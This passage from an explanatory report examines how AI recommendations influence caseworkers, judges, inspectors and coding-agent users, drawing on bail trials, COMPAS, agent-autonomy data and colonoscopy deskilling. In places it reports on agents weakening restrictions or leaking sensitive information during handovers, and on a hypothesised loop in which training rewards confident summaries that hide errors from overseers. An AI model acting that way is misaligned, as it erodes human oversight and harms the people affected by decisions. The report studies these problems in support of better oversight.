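Radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's in 89% of cases when they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and in 91% when they saw the AI's from the start. Revisions after seeing the AI's diagnosis raised the first group's agreement by only about 0.6 points, so that group must have agreed with the AI in roughly 88.4% of cases beforehand. If the second group would have agreed equally often without help, seeing the AI's diagnosis from the start raised its agreement by about 2.6 points,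 four times as much as the revisions did. That ratio is very rough, because the groups were small and each agreement rate has a standard error of about one point. But an office that normally shows the recommendation first could seriously underestimate its influence by counting how often people change a recorded answer after seeing it.

The many findings that were obviously absent also dilute these percentages. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had committed to an answer first. The gap was 11 points for findings that weren't critical to the animal's health and only two points for critical ones. If a housing office calculates switch rates separately for minor and important questions, it could likewise find that its tool influences one kind much more than the other.

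Radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first took no longer overall than the other group, with both averaging about 190 seconds per image. But they found the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged. An organisation that used this procedure for every case might therefore lose some of the benefit of a good tool.

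The bias can also go the other way. A caseworker who knows that the recommendation is coming may put little thought into the provisional answer and then switch readily. And if caseworkers don't normally read the files, asking for their own decision first may make them start reading, so the office would be measuring more careful work than it usually does.

### Withholding the recommendation at random

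An office can avoid relying on switches by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. The tool still processes the hidden cases and stores its recommendations, so that the office can later compare them with what caseworkers decided alone. Because chance determines which cases are hidden, the two groups should be alike in other respects:

- Net influence = agreement with the tool when shown − agreement when hidden

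Net influence would be 98% − 86% = 12 points in Office A and 98% − 97% = 1 point in Office B. If nobody moves away from the tool's answer, net influence equals the share of decisions changed. Dividing that share by the disagreement rate in the hidden cases gives the switch rate.

If each office handled 10,000 applications a month and hid the recommendation in 500 of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points in Office A and 1.5 points in Office B. One month of data would be enough to tell the offices apart, but not to show that Office B's tool has any influence. Deciding 500 cases without the recommendation would take about 83 hours at ten minutes a file.

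Evaluators should compare agreement as well as the overall refusal rate. Suppose that 60 of Office A's 120 switches turned an approval into a refusal and 60 turned a refusal into an approval. The refusal rate would be the same with and without the tool. An evaluator who looked only at that rate would conclude that the tool had no effect, although it had changed the result for 120 people in every 1,000.

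A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did something close to this. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. A risk assessment tool uses age and criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court or commit another crime, and then recommends one of the two options. The tool is a fixed formula, much simpler than modern AI. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges could see the tool's recommendation in a randomly selected half of hearings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

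| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge set cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Showing the judge the tool's recommendation barely changed the overall rate of cash bail, but it raised agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Cash bail became more common where the tool recommended it and less common where it did not, and these changes almost cancelled out. If seeing the recommendation never moved the judge away from it, the switch rate was about 19% (5.6 divided by the 30.1% disagreement rate in cases where the recommendation was hidden). The judge still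 rejected the recommendation in about 24% of the cases where it was shown.

The trial also measures only the net effect on agreement. If the recommendation moved the judge towards the tool's answer in some cases and away from it in others, those changes would offset each other. Given the counts in the table, the recommendation could have changed about half of all decisions, although the judge would have had to react perversely to a great many recommendations. A smaller study in which the judge recorded a decision before seeing the recommendation could check how often that happens. The two methods work well together because random withholding avoids the commitment problem and recorded judgements show individual changes of mind.

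An office could combine these methods. In a random sample of cases, it would record the caseworker's own decision, then show the recommendation before the final decision went out. Comparing those first answers with final decisions in ordinary cases would measure the tool's net influence without counting switches. It would also avoid the main ethical objection to hiding the recommendation, which is that some applicants would lose whatever protection the tool offers. The remaining weakness is that caseworkers may not try as hard on an answer that doesn't count.

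Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial used a different variant, in which the agent always made a recommendation and a coin flip determined what it was. Assuming the analysts always picked one of the two options, reversing the recommendation shifted the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. This method measures influence without hiding anything, but it is hard to justify if one of the options might be wrong, so the housing office couldn't use a coin flip to decide when to recommend a refusal.

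### When decisions change and agreement doesn't

An AI system can change decisions without measurably changing what happens afterwards, so measuring only outcomes can miss its influence. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results from Dane County. Among people with the second-highest score for the risk of a new crime, the share released on a signature bond fell from 58% to 45% when the assessment was available. Across the whole trial, 28% of people in cases with the assessment committed new crimes, compared with 27% in cases without it. Neither this difference nor the differences in missed court dates and days in jail were significant. The researchers' best guesses are that the tool predicted risk poorly and that bail deterred few people.

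Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found almost the reverse in a Colorado child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Access to the scores did not change the overall rate of investigation or lead the teams to investigate more of the children with high scores. By the measures that worked in Dane County, the tool would seem to have had little influence.

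But the teams with access investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the tool. On the study's main index of harm, which combines several kinds of hospital visit, the improvement was small and only just statistically significant. From the teams' discussion notes, Grimon and Mills infer that the score drew workers' attention to information it didn't contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. The tool did not use the current allegation, so workers had to combine it with the score themselves.

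When a tool influences a decision by directing someone's attention, that influence never appears as a switch to the tool's answer. A housing caseworker might see a recommended refusal, phone the applicant's employer about a missing payslip, and approve the application. The log would record an override, even though the tool had prompted the call. Override and switch rates therefore work better for tools whose recommendations people mostly accept or reject than for tools that mainly direct attention. To detect influence on attention, an office needs to withhold the tool's recommendation in randomly chosen cases and measure which applicants got which result, such as approval rates for people with irregular income.

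Random withholding underestimates a tool's influence when caseworkers apply what they learned from the tool to cases where its output is hidden. If it has flagged gig income in every case they have seen for a year, they may look for gig income in the hidden cases too, so those cases no longer show how they would decide without the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that earlier assessments did not affect the judge's later decisions, and they restricted their analysis to first arrests to make this more plausible. Grimon and Mills kept each household in the same group if someone reported it again, so teams would not see a score for a family that was supposed to have none. This solves the problem for individual families, but workers can still carry general lessons from one family to another.

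The effect in Dane County may not be the same size elsewhere, and Grimon and Mills point out that an earlier analysis of the trial covered only one judge. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and found that such tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. A housing office with a more accurate tool and more hurried staff could easily see a different effect, so it has good reason to run its own test.

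### What production logs leave out

Most organisations will start with the logs their systems already produce, but these often lack the necessary information. Young's *Adoption Telemetry* proposes using such logs to work out how far a workforce has adopted an AI tool. The basic record covers each use of the tool, the session length and whether the task succeeded, but not what happened to the output. Young considers this the most important omission for agents whose work people are supposed to review.

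He suggests recording one of five results for each task:

- the agent finished without anyone reviewing its work;
- a person reviewed the work and accepted it;
- a person overrode it;
- the agent passed the task to a person, as designed;
- someone abandoned the task midway.

Without this information, an office where people have stopped checking the AI's work scores best, because it has high completion, few escalations and no overrides. Conversely, an office that has successfully delegated routine work to an agent may seem to be abandoning the agent, because people start fewer sessions themselves.

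Overrides can be hard to record. Suppose an AI system drafts a decision letter and a caseworker writes a different one in another program. To count this as an override, someone has to link the letter to the earlier draft, and Young notes that production systems frequently don't store that link. He has not tested his proposal on this problem. He tried his broader method only on simulated workforces, using thresholds he describes as unvalidated, and he has not implemented the five results.

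Even a complete record of those results wouldn't be enough to measure influence. In Office A, "reviewed and accepted" would cover both the 860 cases where the caseworker agreed with the tool unaided and the 120 where the caseworker switched. The housing office would also need to store:

- the recommendation, the version of the tool, and whether and when the caseworker saw it;
- which documents the caseworker opened, and whether this was before or after seeing the recommendation;
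- the caseworker's own first answer, in a random sample of cases;
- the final decision, the reason for any override, and any later correction on appeal.

Records this detailed could be used to monitor staff, and caseworkers who fear monitoring may behave differently. Young proposes reporting results only for groups of at least 50 users, because scoring individuals would damage the trust that honest data depends on. That seems sensible for reports to management, but it would exclude small offices, and in a large office the average would hide a single caseworker who signs everything unread. Young also warns that people can change their behavior just to score well on a metric once it becomes a target. Caseworkers told to override more often could do so by rejecting recommendations on trivial points.

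Language models make measurement harder still, because their outputs are often not simple recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such outputs can be partly correct or subjective, which makes it difficult to say whether someone relied on them too much. If a tool summarises an applicant's file without recommending anything, the office cannot count how often caseworkers agree with it or change their answer to match it. It can still withhold the summary at random, giving caseworkers only the original documents in some cases, and then compare approval rates for different kinds of applicant. If people whose rent arrears have a complicated explanation are approved less often when the caseworker sees a summary, the summary is influencing decisions. But this comparison covers only caseworkers' decisions. It would miss any effect on the fraud team if that team used the same summaries to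 choose whom to investigate.

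## How does influence spread when outputs are reused?

An organisation approves an AI system for particular decisions, but other people may find its outputs useful too. Suppose the tool in the invented housing-benefit office also puts a risk flag on 1,000 of the 10,000 applications it reads each month. A flag means the caseworker should check the applicant's income documents more carefully. The office reviewed and approved that use, where a false flag wastes about ten minutes of a caseworker's time.

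The software stores the flag in the case file, which the fraud unit can also open. The unit carries out 500 inspections a month, and 400 of them now start from a flag, although nobody reviewed this use. An inspector visits the applicant's home and can suspend payments while questions remain open.

Suppose caseworkers clear 600 of the 1,000 flags, often because the applicant sent the wrong payslip. They record this in their notes, but the flags stay in the files. If the fraud unit picks flagged households to inspect without reading the notes, about 240 of its 400 flag-based inspections will go to people a caseworker has already cleared. The caseworkers may be overseeing the tool well, but the inspectors never see their corrections.

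Influence can spread to new decisions by four routes:

- someone copies an output into another system;
- someone applies the tool to a weightier decision;
- a summary, filter or ranking determines what a person sees;
- an output becomes evidence or training data for later decisions and loses its caveats.

### Copying an output into another system

In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described "undeclared consumers" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, meaning systems that use a model's output as an input without the knowledge of the people who run the model. Typically, a team writes its model's predictions to a file or log that many others can read. An engineer with a deadline finds the file and uses it because it is the most convenient signal. From then on, any change to the model also changes the engineer's system.

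Even an improvement can then do harm. Suppose the housing tool's supplier makes the flag more sensitive because caseworkers would rather check extra files than miss a problem, and flags rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a month. This also doubles the fraud unit's pool of suspects, probably by adding mostly innocent people, and the supplier doesn't know that the unit exists. Fixing a score that runs too high can cause similar trouble, because a second system that has adjusted to the high scores will make new mistakes.

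Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and didn't measure how common undeclared consumers are. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, apply the idea to AI agents, arguing that agents often rely on each other's outputs, stored memory or services without anyone having specified the dependency. They inferred this from earlier research on conventional AI systems, so it is a hypothesis about agents. It seems likely to be right, because an engineer had to build the fraud unit's connection to the flag, whereas an agent that can read the case file could start using the flag in the middle of a task.

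### Applying a tool to a weightier decision

COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, is a well-documented case of outputs being reused. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place and manage offenders and plan their treatment. Its co-creator Tim Brennan later testified that he had wanted to stay away from the courts but had "gradually softened", according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections introduced COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the scores to the reports that judges receive before sentencing. That year, one of the department's officials called the system a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which officers could use the scores at every decision point.

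In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecution told the judge they were relevant to the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

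Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may treat a score as one relevant factor when they:

- divert low-risk offenders from prison;
- assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision;
- set the terms of probation and supervision, or respond to violations.

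A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must carry written cautions, including that the tool was not developed for sentencing, that it identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The court wanted these cautions updated as evidence came in. In a separate opinion, the chief justice added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

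The court had a serious argument for allowing the new use. Many decisions in criminal justice rest on intuition or habit, and a judge with more information may reach a sentence that fits the individual better. But the court's limits on that use are hard to apply. A judge who concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community has largely decided on prison. The requirement for independent factors is also weaker than it sounds. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites both the score and the offender's record is partly counting the same facts twice.

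The safeguards of the original use didn't fully carry over either. The Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with a risk assessment in about 10% of cases, and the maker's guide encouraged them to override it. The court expected judges to use their discretion too, but according to a second separate opinion, the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

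How much the score influenced Loomis's sentence is uncertain. The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. If so, its counterfactual influence was zero, but he was describing his own decision in a hearing about whether to redo it. In another Wisconsin case, reported by ProPublica, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After seeing Zilly's scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, after Brennan had testified, the judge said he would probably have given 18 months without COMPAS, and he reduced the sentence to that.

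*Loomis* applies only in Wisconsin, but *Predicting Future Criminals* (Lu, 2025) describes it as a foundational framework for a question on which US courts have set few precedents.

### Determining what a person sees

A tool can also gain influence by selecting what people look at. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a company that adopts a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. The model is still approved only as a summariser, although it now affects which documents people read.

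Suppose the fraud unit's software lists flagged households first, and inspectors choose their 400 flag-based visits from the first 600 names. They never consider the other 400 flagged households or most of the 9,000 unflagged ones, even though rejecting a third of the names they see looks like independent judgement. An audit of their decisions would miss the households they never considered, because nobody decided against visiting them.

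AI agents filter information for each other in a similar way. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) considers an agent that searches the web before answering a question. The next component usually receives the search query, the results and the answer, but no indication of whether the agent doubted that one search was enough or whether the answer depends on a single weak source. A caseworker who receives three old letters from such an agent can read them carefully and still not know that a fourth would have changed their assessment.

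One check is to give people some cases that the tool did not select. If inspectors chose 25 of their 500 monthly visits at random, the office would gradually learn what the ranking missed. But inspectors would then visit 25 households a month without any grounds for suspicion. Reviewing those households' paperwork instead would be less intrusive and might be enough.

### Losing the caveats

When someone summarises an output, the facts in it tend to survive better than the conditions on their use. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Facts Without Rules* with 36 invented scenarios in areas such as human resources and medical administration. One AI agent summarised a conversation for another. The conversation contained facts needed for the next task, along with sensitive information and rules about it, such as "for the coordinator only". On a scale from 0 (all rules lost) to 1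 (all rules intact), ordinary summaries scored about 0.80. A 25-word limit reduced the score to about 0.57, but the summaries still kept almost all the facts needed for the task.

The wording of a rule also mattered. With vague wording such as "use discretion", the second agent disclosed the sensitive information in 73%, 50% or 38% of cases, depending on the model. With explicit restrictions, every model disclosed it in fewer than 15% of cases. The models were GPT-5-mini and two open models with 32 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Agents that saw the full rules directly still leaked information, so summarising was not the only cause.

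Instructions can also weaken when one agent passes them to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examined this using fixed restrictions, such as a missing approval that should stop the work. When the restriction was passed on directly, an auditing model found no loss in 120 cases. It found a loss in 28% of cases when the handover mentioned a plan or deadline first, and also in 28% when the handover left the missing approval for someone else to sort out later.

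Adding a confidence score to an output is of limited help. *LProp* (2026) points out that a score doesn't convey the alternatives behind it, which a later step would need to revise the judgement. An inspector who reads "undeclared income, 70%" knows that the tool might be wrong, but not that the most likely innocent explanation is an out-of-date payslip.

Outputs can also return to the tool as training data. Suppose 5% of households commit fraud, whether or not they are flagged, so the flag doesn't help predict fraud. The unit finds 20 frauds in its 400 flag-based inspections and five in its other 100 inspections, which are all of unflagged households. The supplier then trains a new version on records that treat every household without a detected fraud as honest. In those records, 2% of the 1,000 flagged households committed fraud, compared with about 0.06% of the 9,000 others. Flagged households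 now appear 36 times as likely to commit fraud, only because inspectors checked a much larger share of them. Sculley and colleagues suggest some randomisation to reduce such feedback loops, which is another reason for the 25 random checks.

### Tracing the flag

To find out where the flag goes, the housing office can start by using its access logs to list every account that read the flag in the past three months, including automated ones. A nightly job that copies thousands of flags to the fraud unit would stand out. An inspector who opens one case file might be missed, because the log may record that someone opened the file but not which part they read.

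Data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and where it went next, can extend the search. It might connect the flag to the nightly job, the job to a spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet to the inspection list. Sculley and colleagues describe a tool that lets engineers annotate data sources and automatically checks that every dependency has an annotation. But the record stops when someone retypes the flag or mentions it in an email.

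Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the office starts from decisions and works backwards. It could pick 50 recent inspections at random and ask each inspector what prompted the visit, with the file open to help them remember. If 40 started from a flag, the share among all inspections would probably be between two thirds and nine tenths. Inspectors may not know how much the flag swayed them, but they can often say where they found the name.

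The office should do this early, because uses that nobody recorded may be impossible to reconstruct. Wisconsin's education department issued dropout-risk scores for pupils in grades 6 to 9 from 2012 to 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on how they responded.

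Tracing shows that 400 of the 500 inspections start from a flag. If inspectors would have visited 100 of those households anyway, for example because of tip-offs, the flag changed only 300 of the 500 choices, or 60%. It also steered inspectors away from 300 other households. The office could estimate the flag's effect by hiding it from the fraud unit in a random sample of files.

Once the office has found the uses, it needs a register of them. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents, a register of problems that includes undocumented connections, missing traces and unclear ownership. The housing office's register might look like this:

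| Later decision | What it uses | Stakes | Owner | Reviewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How closely to check income documents | Flag and its reasons | Low: about ten minutes of work | Head of casework | Yes |
| Which households to inspect | Flag alone | High: home visit, possible loss of payments | Head of fraud unit | No |
| Which applications to process first | Flag, as a sorting order | Medium: late payment, perhaps rent arrears | Operations manager | No |
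| How to train the next version | Inspection results | High: affects all future applicants | Nobody yet | No |

The owner should be the person responsible for the later decision, who can stop using the flag if it proves unsuitable. The tool's manager also needs the register to know whom to warn before changing anything.

Each decision needs its own row because the same error can have very different consequences. RisCanvi, a tool that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, informs decisions about parole, sentence conditions and rehabilitation programmes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that it missed 84% of the people released in 2019 who later reoffended. Such an error could leave a prisoner without treatment when it affects a rehabilitation decision, or free someone who commits a new crime when it affects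 a parole decision.

### What the remedies miss

A purpose label is a statement of what an output is for. Sculley and colleagues argue that a prediction should come with information about the model that made it and how others should use it. But Loomis's report was clearly labeled, and the prosecution still used the scores to argue about his sentence.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings about machine advice that the Wisconsin Supreme Court had required. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to make bail decisions in 50 past cases. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their decisions. Strong graphical warnings, combined with feedback and payment for accuracy, made participants less likely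 to follow the tool, but mostly when the tool was closer to the truth. Judges may respond differently from lay people, but the study is a good reason not to depend on warnings alone.

Labels work better when software can enforce them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a list of who was allowed to see each piece of information reduced leaks to 0 of 48 cases on both main models. With an incorrect list, leaks rose to 44 of 48. The researchers built the correct list from answers they already knew, but in the housing office, someone would have to decide whether the fraud unit belonged on the list, and the software would enforce a wrong entry as reliably as a right one.

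Access limits could keep the flag on the caseworkers' screen and out of the general case file. That would stop the nightly job, but it would not stop a caseworker from writing "flagged as high risk" in notes that inspectors have good reason to read. Limits also need upkeep, since an AI agent's permissions can remain in place after the task that justified them has ended.

An expiry date would remove a flag after, say, 60 days, when the applicant's income may have changed. This works only if the office makes a new assessment when one is needed. Catalan prisoners should have a RisCanvi assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps in most prisoners' records. If RisCanvi scores expired after six months, staff would often have none. Expiry also doesn't remove what a newer model has already learned from old flags.

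Re-approval would require the fraud unit to get permission before using the flag. The office might agree if inspectors excluded cleared flags and had some other reason for each visit. But the unit has to realise it needs permission, and its inspectors may think they are just reading a case file. Regular checks of what a system now does, which Erpenbach calls "functional continuity review", could find some unreported uses.

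Copied text can escape all four remedies. Suppose a caseworker writes that the tool flagged possible undeclared income because a payslip was missing. An AI summary shortens this to "flagged for undeclared income". An inspector then writes "suspected undeclared income", and a year later a summary of the applicant's next claim mentions "previous suspicion of fraud". By then the original flag has expired, no label or access rule applies to the new sentence, and a search for the original wording wouldn't find it. Wang and colleagues tried deleting exact phrases automatically, which only partly solved their problem.

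The office can prevent some of this by having the AI write every summary from the original file. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents that passed on rules they had worked out for themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record prevented that loss. The fraud unit could also store a link to the flag instead of a copy, so inspectors would see when a caseworker cleared it. But a link exposes the unit to every change in the tool, so it should also show the version and date.

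Neither measure covers a printout, an email to another agency or an inspector's memory. For those, the best safeguard is probably a rule that, before visiting, the inspector must open the current file and give a reason for the visit that doesn't come from the flag or from anything written because of it.

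## Does reliance on an AI system grow over time?

An AI system can gain influence even when nobody finds a new use for its output, because the people who already use it may come to rely on it more. A gradual rise in reliance that nobody decided on is called creeping reliance. The usual signs are that people override the system less often and approve its output faster. But an organisation that sees these signs in its logs can't tell whether anything is wrong, because three different changes could produce them:

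- The system has improved, so people have good reason to trust it more.
- People check less than they used to, although they could still find the errors if they looked.
- People have lost some of the skill they need to recognise an error.

Suppose the invented housing-benefit tool makes 400 wrong recommendations among its first month's 10,000. Caseworkers read every file, recognise 75% of the errors and never override a correct recommendation, so they override 300. Two years later, they override only 150 a month. Any of the three changes could explain this:

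| | First month | Better tool | Less checking | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Files caseworkers read | All | All | Half | All |
| Errors they recognise in files they read | 75% | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Overrides | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions sent out | 100 | 50 | 250 | 250 |

The override rate halves in every case, from 3% to 1.5%, but the number of wrong decisions halves only if the tool has improved. Otherwise, that number rises to two and a half times what it was. The remedies differ too. More time might get caseworkers to read the files again, but it wouldn't help someone who reads the whole file and no longer sees what is wrong with it.

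The changes can also happen together. Checking less can make sense if the tool has improved enough. If it made only 40 errors a month, caseworkers who read half the files would let 25 wrong decisions through, far fewer than the original 100. But people who check less also get less practice, so they could eventually lose the skill even if checking less was reasonable.

### How supervision of a coding agent changes

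Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people change the way they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to connect their software to Anthropic's Claude models. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions and see how experienced each user is. The API data covers many more kinds of use, but only as separate "tool calls", such as an agent running a program or sending a message, and Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions.

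By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

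Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience, rather than giving up supervision. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, so a fall in approvals doesn't by itself show that oversight has declined. But the two trends don't show that it has held up, either. Both are averages, so the people who interrupt more might not be the ones who auto-approve. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had already received enough help.

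The most important missing number is how many errors users failed to notice. An interruption rate of 9% might be excellent if about 9% of turns went wrong in a way a user could have spotted, but it would be poor if 30% did. Without this figure, Anthropic can't use its data to distinguish justified trust from reduced checking.

The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions would have taken about five a day. People who used the agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start. If so, part of the rise from 20% to over 40% reflects which users stayed rather than a change in their behavior.

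On the public API, people were less involved in complex work. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It can't check the second explanation because it doesn't know how experienced API users are. Both percentages are upper bounds, since Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

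Some of the growing trust may well be justified. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people stepping in less because the agent needed less help. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded. If it missed the same mistakes as the staff did, the measured success rate would be too high, and the drop in interventions would partly reflect mistakes that nobody caught.

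The longest stretches of independent work grew as well. The top 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, although a typical turn still took about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as evidence that better models weren't the only cause. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. So the average user can seem more cautious simply because many beginners have joined.

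All of this evidence comes from one company's products, and mostly from programming, where people can test the output by running it. A housing caseworker can't test a refusal that way. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower or look different where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

### Does overseeing an AI system make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistakes, a person has to follow what it is doing, think critically about it and understand the underlying work. But agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its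 tests. The agent also takes over the work that used to maintain their skills.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training could produce agents that write more confident, simplified summaries, which would make errors even harder to notice. Approvals would then rise even though neither the work nor the checking had improved.

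The argument goes back to Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about the automation of industrial plants. Automation leaves the human operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails, but taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Without practice, the experienced operator loses that fine control. Diagnosing a fault also takes cognitive skill, which is closer to what a caseworker needs.

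Bainbridge attributed the loss of skill to lack of practice, but people who oversee a system can still get practice. A caseworker who reads the file and reaches a decision before looking at the recommendation is still practising, unlike one who signs files unread. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer therefore seems too broad, and the risk is greatest for people who watch a system without ever doing the work themselves. The commentary *Ironies of automation* (2020) points out that Bainbridge also assumed people had once done every task that a machine now performs. Newer caseworkers may never have learned to do the work unaided, so measuring only the decline in skill would miss the problem.

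Much of the evidence cited in Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is not quite about long-term oversight. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but they were using AI to do a task, not supervising an agent. Developers' own reports of boredom and shallow review are more relevant. They suggest that people check less, as one would also expect from the approval fatigue that builds up within a coding session. The reports don't show that the same people would catch fewer errors after a year of overseeing agents even if they tried hard.

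Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while a long plan is already under way, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but the rise in interruptions among Claude Code users might be adaptation. We could only tell by measuring how many errors they miss.

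### Endoscopists before and after AI

Colonoscopy offers a more direct test because doctors do the same task with and without AI. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers.

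Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, endoscopists used the AI or not depending on the date of the procedure. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

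The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

The study was observational, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that fatigue or time pressure could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may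 just have changed their habits.

The results with AI switched on also complicate the picture. Endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than those working without it in the same months but fewer than before the AI arrived. If the software helps, one would expect the assisted rate to exceed the old one. Perhaps the heavier workload lowered both rates. Or perhaps the endoscopists had become less attentive in general, and the AI made up for only part of that. (After adjustment, the difference between the assisted rate and the old rate wasn't statistically significant, so it could also be chance.)

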